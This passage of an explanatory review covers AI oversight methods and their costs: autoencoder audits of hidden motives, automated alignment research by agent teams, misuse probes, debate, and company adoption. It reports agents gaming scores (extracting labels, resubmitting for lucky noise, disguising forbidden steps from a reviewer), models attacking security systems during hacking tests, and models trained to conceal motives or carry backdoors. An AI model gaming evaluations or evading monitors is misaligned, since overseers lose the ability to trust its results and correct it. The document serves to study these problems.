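Auditors that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, and the autoencoder's descriptions did help them. A developer that can search its own data should therefore try that first. The descriptions are more useful when the motive has no obvious source in the data, or when an outside auditor can't access the data.

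The choice of layer favoured the descriptions in this experiment. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described particular biases but never the general idea. An auditor facing an unknown motive would have no earlier work to guide the choice of layer and might need a separate autoencoder for each of several layers, which would multiply *F*.

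A success rate of 12–15% also means that most audits fail. If runs were independent, a developer would need 19 to 24 of them for a 95% chance of at least one correct report, compared with about 100 at a success rate of 3%. The developer would then have to identify the correct report among many wrong ones. The success rate also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

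AI auditors save people a great deal of reading. If each description is 500 tokens long, the descriptions of 50 tokens from one response come to about 19,000 words, which would take a person 78 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading them for 50 responses in each of the 16 evaluations used to study test awareness would take more than 1,000 hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader for this. People also graded 186 descriptions by hand, which is about five hours of reading, and agreed with the grader on 97%. For the auditing experiment, two of the researchers graded 22 reports, adjusted an AI grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, and then had it grade the rest.

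With this arrangement, human work depends more on the number of questions than on the number of transcripts, since people must design and check a grader for each new question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difficult even for test awareness, because a description may mention exam-style formatting without implying that the model suspects a test.

### False details and the work of checking them

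The descriptions are often wrong about the text the model is reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures for Opus 4.6 showing that 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Anyone can catch that error by reading the passage, but there is no similar way to check a claim about what the model intends.

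The training objective helps to explain this, because the reconstructor needs enough information to rebuild one activation, and a description can supply it while getting many facts wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one publicly released pair, using the pair's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one false claim inserted only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points the difference could be due to chance.

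*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained a pair for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on deliberately false summaries. Although 99.3% of this pair's claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair trained on honest summaries. Even with honest summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The model and dataset were small, and the Opus 4.6 descriptions are far more accurate, but the experiment rules out using reconstruction quality as evidence that a description is true. Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the last passage of a description, which usually covers the final token and can be right while everything before it is wrong.

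Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. They asked Claude for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one token, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld argue that the edit may have acted like a new instruction, in which case the result wouldn't show that the original description accurately described a belief. The set-up is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce Claude's behaviour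 through its public interface.

Some checks take little work. Broad claims about theme and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and gives little weight to single details. Confirming a cause takes longer. It required varying prompts and inspecting training data for language switching, and building an attribution graph for the misreported calculation, which Šekrst and Geld say takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt. The descriptions reduce the time needed to think of an explanation, but someone still has to test it, and a plausible false description can misdirect an investigation.

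### Cheaper models that answer questions

The term "activation oracle" usually means a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million questions with known answers, such as whether a review is positive or which words came just before. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this took 90 chip-hours on H200s, about a sixth of what reinforcement learning took for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. The oracles also worked on models that had been trained to hide something. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it, and an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

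Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two starting points for training an oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. They started from verbalizers taken from their natural language autoencoders, and from models that had learned only to reproduce the words preceding an activation. The simpler models were often competitive and took less compute to train, although some ignored the question and went on reproducing text. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the verbalizers better oracles, and sometimes the verbalizer trained only on summaries did better. They conclude that their method is not currently the most practical way to get a good oracle.

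Oracles also take less compute to use, because their answers can be short. If a question and its answer took 40 tokens together, asking about each of 50 tokens in a 2,000-token response would take about as much compute as writing the response once, instead of 12.5 times as much. That is still far too much for monitoring all traffic, but an auditor could cover about 12 times as many transcripts with the same compute.

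The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model treats the user as Russian may answer yes because the question makes it plausible. A description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%, and they sometimes gave made-up explanations with complete confidence. An auditor could use full descriptions on a few puzzling transcripts to work out what to ask, then put that question to an oracle across a larger sample.

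## Automated researchers and what they can improve

AI agents can search for better oversight methods as well as use the ones people have built. In two studies from 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents a safety problem, the means to run experiments and a score to raise. The agents soon outscored human researchers. Both problems were outcome-gradable, meaning a program could measure progress without a person's judgement. Much oversight work can't be measured this way, so automated research can improve an approach only to the extent that a program can score what people want from it.

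### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training for the first study, published in April, because PGR provides such a score. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result on held-out questions was a PGR of 0.23.

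Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same task in parallel, each in its own sandbox with all the correct labels removed. They shared findings and code, and could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents weren't much cheaper than people in total. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour the second study paid its human participants. For a similar sum, the agents did 800 hours of work in five days and produced a far better result. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned known ones.

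People still made one useful contribution during the search by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. More detailed guidance was harmful, as agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a quick experiment first and drop an idea if it failed.

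### A method that needs sixteen models

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines a label-free probe with weak-to-strong training:

1. At every layer of the strong model, the method looks for a direction with a label-free probe like the one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, giving it each comparison with the two replies in both orders. It keeps the layer where this works best. The probe can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the reading that agrees more often with the weak supervisor.
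2. If the probe and the weak supervisor agree on an example, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it gets almost no weight.
3. The strong model trains once on a sample drawn according to these weights.
4. The method then makes small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and moves towards the changes that make the model's answers more confident and more consistent.
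5. It does all this from 16 random starting points and averages the 16 resulting models, leaving out the most extreme answers.

Step 4 needs no labels, because it measures only how well the model agrees with itself:

fitness = average of (1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the first reply being better, and *q* is the probability it gives to the other reply being better when the order is reversed. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the example scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that prefers whichever reply comes first might give 0.9 both times, and the example would then score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

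The method takes 16 training runs instead of one. Each of the 16 models processes every comparison in both orders, so a single verdict takes 32 runs of the strong model. Elicitation normally adds nothing to the per-use cost *v*, but here *v* would be 31 times the cost of running the model once. A developer could avoid this per-use cost by training one more model to imitate the combined answers, if the imitation were accurate enough.

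PGR doesn't count any of this, so the agents had no reason to prefer methods that use less compute, though they did find some. One reached 0.78 and produces a single model that answers in one run, which a company might well prefer. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy whatever labels the models learned from. If the ceiling in the PGR formula is a single student trained on correct labels, part of the 0.93 may come from averaging rather than from better use of weak supervision.

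### Transfer to other tasks, and cheating

To test whether the agents' methods generalized, the researchers applied two of them to new tasks. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's initial guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

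The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's training system and data on helpful replies, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, then corrects its labels using the strong model's initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. The team had asked the model only for a single-letter choice and suspects that letting it reason first would have helped. The result is discouraging for this method but provides little evidence about the others.

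Besides extracting correct labels from the scoring server, the agents found other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or figured out which language model had written each solution and how often that model was right. Some trained with many random seeds, kept whichever scored best on the test, and built the next round on it. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

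Anthropic disqualified the entries that cheated, but agents that didn't cheat could still submit without limit. The best of a very large number of attempts is partly luck, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence. But Wen and colleagues warn that some of the shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so passing such a test doesn't prove that a method is sound.

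### Ten failures that come with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used many scores instead of one. It had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, harmful bias and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. After reading a shared survey of earlier research, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agent couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model.

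Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers measured what share of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

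*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports the share of the gap closed for each failure, from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. The top methods also improved scores for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

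For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the agents' best results across several runs, each with more than a hundred attempts, and the 20% is the average of six people's single proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

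The price difference is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. (The $22 an hour in the April study included the computing for experiments.) Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of some 150 methods, whereas a human idea that took eight hours would cost $1,200. These figures leave out the chips for training and testing, as well as the work people did to choose and validate the benchmarks, which the agents needed before they could start.

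Human advice during the search seems to have mattered less than it did in April. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The two studies used different models and tasks, and all the agents in the August study could read the same literature survey, which may have supplied the ideas that people had to supply before.

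Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

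That number overstates the saving. The usual procedure has to address far more than ten failures, and the early version had already learned some of what it needed. The 65% score comes from Petri, an automated tool that stages difficult conversations. The main experiments had used Petri as an independent check, but here the agent optimized its data against it. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

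A monitor looked for cheating in all 1,601 runs and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve it. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reports. The 2.4% is a minimum, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and could catch only what it recognized as cheating. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but cautions that later models may not.

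Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks and explicitly distinguished them from scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they describe as hard to supervise. The study therefore shows that agents can cheaply reduce bad behaviour that people already know how to measure, but not that they can work out how to oversee a model whose answers nobody can check.

### A search for better probes

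Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve probes that detect cyberattack requests. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. They started it from an ordinary attention probe and set it to lower a weighted error rate. After about 2,500 designs, AlphaEvolve had closed roughly half of the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe.

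The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting point and 2.64% for the probe the researchers designed and selected themselves. In repeated comparisons, the human design beat the automated one 51% of the time, so the experiment found no clear difference between them. AlphaEvolve also independently found one of the researchers' main ideas, using the highest-scoring token instead of averaging over all tokens. Unlike the 16-model method, its discoveries leave *v* almost unchanged, because every design it tried was tiny compared with the language model it monitored.

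The search took a lot of human work to set up. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, checking it against measures the system isn't optimizing, and fixing the scoring before running a larger one. Some of the early progress came from lucky random seeds. When they used AlphaEvolve to write attack prompts for testing the probes, it produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing response as a successful attack.

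In any search of this kind, the compute needed to test one candidate is multiplied by the number of candidates. Training on very long inputs takes 22 times as much compute, which hardly matters for a single probe but would have made the search far more compute-intensive, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve train its designs only on short inputs.

### What a program can score

Elicitation, debate and interpretability differ in how easily a program can grade attempts to improve them, and in how well a good grade would predict success on problems without known answers.

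| | What a program can score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | PGR on questions with correct labels | Whether the model also reports what it knows when nobody can check |
| Debate | A judge's accuracy on questions with known answers | Whether people judge as AI models do, and whether the protocol helps on harder questions |
| Interpretability | Detection of known misuse or of flaws that researchers planted | Whether flaws that arise by themselves leave the same traces |

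Elicitation suits automation best because, once a dataset has correct labels, an agent can test a method in hours without asking anyone to judge the results, and can do this hundreds of times. But a method with a high PGR may not work as well elsewhere. One that corrects a small Qwen model's mistakes may fail on human mistakes, and Wen and colleagues add that methods found on small models may not suit large ones. Testing each method on several new datasets, as they recommend, would expose tricks that depend on one dataset, but it couldn't show how the method performs on questions without correct labels.

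There seems to be no published study in which agents search for better debate protocols or training methods. The closest method in the April study trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one, but people tuned it by hand. Human researchers also did the recent work on protocols, including that of Li and colleagues and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which has two agents look for the exact point on which they disagree instead of arguing assigned sides.

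The judge may be part of the reason. If the judge is an AI model, an agent could test debate protocols as quickly as it tests elicitation methods, but debate affects AI judges and people differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also argues that experiments must record what a judge believed beforehand, because a correct verdict may only reflect what the judge already knew. An agent scored on final accuracy alone could do well by making debates easy for judges who already knew the answer.

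Using people as judges avoids the first problem but makes a search slow. An experimenter needs about 1,500 judgements of each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 58% to 63%, so testing 150 protocols would take 225,000 judgements. In the October study, each human judgement of a debate took two and a half minutes and cost 70 pence. At those rates, the tests would take more than 9,000 hours and cost about £160,000. A company could screen protocols with AI judges and try only the best few on people, but it might discard the protocols that help people most.

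The test questions may also be unsuitable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* notes that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge can't see the reference material. A protocol that passes on hidden facts well may not help a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. Debate theory is easier to automate in one respect, because a proof checker can confirm that a protocol has the properties its designer claims, though it can't confirm the assumptions about human judges.

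Interpretability falls between elicitation and debate in how easily progress can be scored. Probes for misuse are easy to score, as AlphaEvolve's search shows, because experts can label the requests. Agents can also describe sparse autoencoder features and look for new ones, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can research sparse autoencoders without human help. But the convenient scores are often poor measures of understanding. Partly random dictionaries do almost as well as trained ones on the usual tests, and a natural language autoencoder can rebuild activations from descriptions full of false claims. An agent told to raise either score could succeed without making a model any easier to understand.

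Detecting planted flaws is a better target. Researchers can train a hidden motive into a model, as Anthropic did with a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and score an agent's tools by how often they reveal it. Researchers can do this scoring because they already know the motive, even though the model conceals it. But every test case comes from some method of planting flaws, and a tool may learn to recognize the method rather than the flaw. Reserving some methods for a final test would catch the most obvious cases of this, but a motive that arose during ordinary training might still look different from all the planted ones.

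### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if the research agents aren't attempting sabotage. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts can reliably agree (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

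Deciding whether a new model is safe involves at least two tasks of this kind. The first is judging how much substitute measures, such as honesty tests and probes, reveal about whether the model would cause a catastrophe, since researchers can't release it to find out. The second is combining the results into an overall probability, although many of them share the same assumptions.

The second task can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous model safe by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten studies would be wrong about a dangerous model is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false in a way that makes every study wrongly find a dangerous model safe, the chance that all ten would be wrong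 is at least 5%.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think they would be harder to catch in automated research, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and copies of the same model tend to make the same ones. Agents also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Later experiments would expose the errors in most sciences, but in this one the first clear sign of a mistake might be the harm done by a released model.

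Debate and elicitation are two possible remedies, but Bowkis and colleagues find both incomplete. Training agents on easier tasks works only if the skill carries over to the hard ones, and nobody can measure whether it does. Debate can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of these will still need difficult judgements, and existing protocols have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

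*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research group Arcadia Impact, provides some evidence that people miss errors. It describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. At ten minutes each, reading 200 submissions would take 33 hours, about twice as long as the agents took to produce them. In the first project, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done useful work. But interviews with the agents during the run showed that one had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to take advantage of noise in the score.

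Another project had no clear measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and AI judges graded the post. After about 150 submissions it had barely changed, because the agents had found that identical text could receive very different scores and kept resubmitting it. The researchers then changed the scoring weights, and the agents found that half of the score now came from a debater. They ran their own debates, concluded that these were noisy too, and went back to resubmitting. A repeat with a different model produced much the same behaviour. The researchers say that asking for evidence on only one side may have encouraged this, so the project isn't a fair test of debate as a way to grade research.

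The most successful project succeeded by accident. The agents were supposed to plant a backdoor that would survive further training. Their first attempts achieved the highest possible score, so they designed harder tests and found a method that worked. Bowkis and colleagues warn that measures invented by agents may contain flaws that spread to all later research. In this case the researchers could check the result, and the new measures were better than the original.

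One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that automated research can make difficult work easier to check. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on oversight, generalization and transparency, and that people could then use the improved methods to evaluate less tangible research. Anthropic similarly hopes that if agents found a weak-to-strong training method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train other agents to judge work that has no automatic score. This might work, but developers would still have to test the first such method on tasks where the resulting judgments are hard to verify, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

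A second reply is that refusing to automate safety research has its own risks if companies keep building more capable models anyway. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that human researchers are slow and few, and that a difficult problem may need a lot of work in a short time. This is a good reason to automate the crisp parts, where the two Anthropic studies give the strongest evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't make the results of the fuzzy parts any more trustworthy.

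Other critics doubt that agents can do the harder research. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports on a study, co-written by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, that assessed only two papers written by agents. The agents abandoned promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. A reader of the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* worries instead that better ways of combining evidence won't help if everyone has asked the wrong question. The reader gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met the specification, and only researchers from outside the field asked whether pilots understood what it was doing.

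Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to make some fuzzy problems scorable. Researchers could use questions that only specialists can answer, and measure how much a method such as debate helps non-specialists. They could also give agents the notes from a finished research project that is too recent to be in the training data, and see whether the agents reach the conclusions that later proved right. Both would give automated researchers a more relevant target than today's benchmarks, but they would require specialists' time and a steady supply of newly finished projects, since each project stops being useful once it enters the training data.

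## What AI companies have adopted and why

By late 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all using interpretability in commercial products, mostly as probes that monitor for misuse. Anthropic also used it to audit new models before release. The public evidence on debate and label-free elicitation still comes from experiments. Cost explains much of this difference, but companies have adopted some expensive safeguards, usually after an incident or because a new model could do more damage than earlier ones.

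### What is in use

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes read activations while a model serves customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added similar activation classifiers against cyberattack misuse with GPT-5.6, but it doesn't give their cost.

For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a second kind of monitor to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get to review the action and continue. If another company's software sent the task, the task stops. This is chain-of-thought monitoring, which competes with all three approaches. It uses the model's reasoning as written, without a debater to dispute it, training to make it more truthful, or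 activations to compare it with.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company using interpretability in audits before release. Besides using a natural language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, it trained a sparse autoencoder for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, the sparse autoencoder covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behavior.

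Even at Anthropic, interpretability supplies only part of the evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives seven considerations to support the claim that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. One is "exploratory interpretability investigations", and others include tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI's published tests of Astra are mostly about behaviour. In one, models given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

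Companies disclose much less about how they train their models. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several lines of work, from changes in pretraining to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention debate or label-free elicitation, but with so little disclosed, this is weak evidence that it doesn't use them. The experiments closest to production are the label-free reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet, the debate training of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the weak-to-strong trial on Anthropic's production data, which produced almost no gain. Anthropic also lists newer research on elicitation, such as "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning.

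| Use | Method | Company | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Probes for misuse | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Interpretability |
| Live monitoring | Classifiers that check written reasoning and actions | OpenAI | None of the three |
| Audits before release | Sparse and natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Interpretability |
| Audits before release | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave | OpenAI | None of the three |
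| Published experiments | Debate training | Google DeepMind | Debate |
| Published experiments | Weak-to-strong and label-free training | Anthropic, OpenAI | Elicitation |

### Margins, refusals and release dates

A per-use cost reduces the profit on every request. Suppose a company sells an answer for $1.00 and spends 60 cents on the compute to produce it, which leaves 40 cents to cover everything else. With the overheads of three safeguards described earlier, the 40 cents shrinks as follows:

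| Safeguard | Added compute | What remains of the 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe with a second-stage classifier | 1% | 39.4 cents |
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | 23.7% | 25.8 cents |
| One critique and one vote on every answer | 63% | 2.2 cents |

The prices are invented, but in any business where compute is a large share of the price, an overhead that looks moderate as a share of compute can take most of the profit margin.

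False alarms can cost a company more than compute does, because customers who get a refusal may go elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in a reply to a critic, reproduced in the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company wants its biology classifiers to miss almost nothing, so they also block a good deal of legitimate work, despite months of effort to improve them. He adds that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.

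Jan Leike describes an earlier case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely used, though Leike cautions that the products also differed in other ways. OpenAI expects similar friction with Astra, and warns that its monitors may interrupt work not directly related to cybersecurity, particularly during long agent runs. A more accurate monitor is therefore worth money to a company even if it uses as much compute as the old one.

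A fixed cost does the most commercial harm when it delays a release. Engineers can train a probe while other preparations continue, but debate training changes the model itself, so the final safety tests can't begin until it is finished. Amodei gives an example of a delayed release. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

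### Falling prices and relative cost

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that the cost of oversight might seem a temporary problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost, at different dates, of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

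This trend lowers the absolute cost of oversight, but it lowers the overhead only if the overseer gets cheaper faster than the product. Suppose a company always sells its newest model, at a steady cost of 10 cents per answer, and checks every answer in one of three ways. If the 13-fold rate holds for two years, the overheads are:

| Check on each answer | Today | After one year | After two years |
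|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the newest model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Today's model, kept as the overseer | 100% | 8% | 0.6% |
| A person who costs $1 per answer | 1,000% | 1,000% | 1,000% |

In the second row, the overseer stays the same while the product improves. Engels and colleagues found that oversight generally fails more often as the capability gap between the two widens, so the company would be saving money by accepting a weaker check.

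Debate can use a weak judge, but it needs a strong critic, whose cost rises and falls with the product's. On the earlier assumptions, even a free judge would reduce the overhead of debating every answer only from 63% to 50%. The cost of a natural language autoencoder also follows the product's as long as its verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes. Falling prices hardly reduce the overhead of probes, but that overhead is tiny at any price.

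Human work becomes more expensive relative to AI work. If the company in the example kept selling the same model, an answer would cost less than a cent after a year, and the $1 human check would go from ten times the cost of the answer to 130 times. This pressures companies to replace human checkers with AI models, whether or not the models are good enough.

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competition drives the price down. If so, a company that launches three months after a rival reaches the same level would enter a market where that performance costs about a third of what it did at first. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that customers have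 little reason to stay with one supplier when a cheaper and better service is always a few weeks or months away.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A reader of their post expects the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly than benchmark costs, because it includes retries, verification and the person who signs off on the result. The post and its comments include no measurements of that cost. If the reader is right, though, checking will make up a growing share of what customers pay for, and companies would have a commercial reason to get better at it.

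### Safety work that pays for itself

Some AI safety researchers base a strategy on companies' commercial reasons for adopting safety techniques. They call safety work an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it to raise profits within about a year, and say a technique has a "negative alignment tax" if it makes a model both safer and more capable. They argue that companies would adopt such techniques without regulation and that rivals would have to copy them. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike notes that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training.

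Human feedback taught these models both to follow instructions and to avoid harmful answers. Customers wanted models that follow instructions, but they complain about the refusals that come from training against harmful answers. A company that asked its reviewers to reward only helpfulness might have made an even more popular product, so the gain doesn't show that every part of the training was commercially worthwhile.

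Debate could be commercially valuable for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers. A company that trains a model to write advice or research reports needs a judge, and a model that learns to fool an AI judge becomes a worse product. In the DeepMind experiment, debate prevented the late loss of accuracy that occurred without a critic. But a program that checked the final answers did better still, so debate has little to offer where such programs exist, as they do for much of mathematics and coding. The experiment provides no evidence about open-ended tasks. Training with debate would also take at least 1.7 times as much compute, by the earlier estimate, and perhaps several times as much.

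The saving from elicitation is easier to see, because a company would need human labels only for testing, and Anthropic's label-free assistant did about as well on average as one trained on human labels. But the commercial benefit ends where customers can't tell the difference. An assistant that repeats a popular misconception may please users as much as one that gives the correct answer it learned in training.

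Interpretability has already helped Anthropic trace a visible fault, the replies in the wrong language, to bad training data. Any company would pay to fix such a fault, whether or not it cared about safety. Probes cost less than the classifiers they replaced and let Anthropic refuse fewer harmless requests, but they still add cost and turn some customers away compared with having no monitor at all. Their advantages over classifiers make a company more likely to choose probes once it has decided to monitor misuse, but that decision probably has more to do with liability, reputation and the threat of regulation.

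### The parts that don't sell

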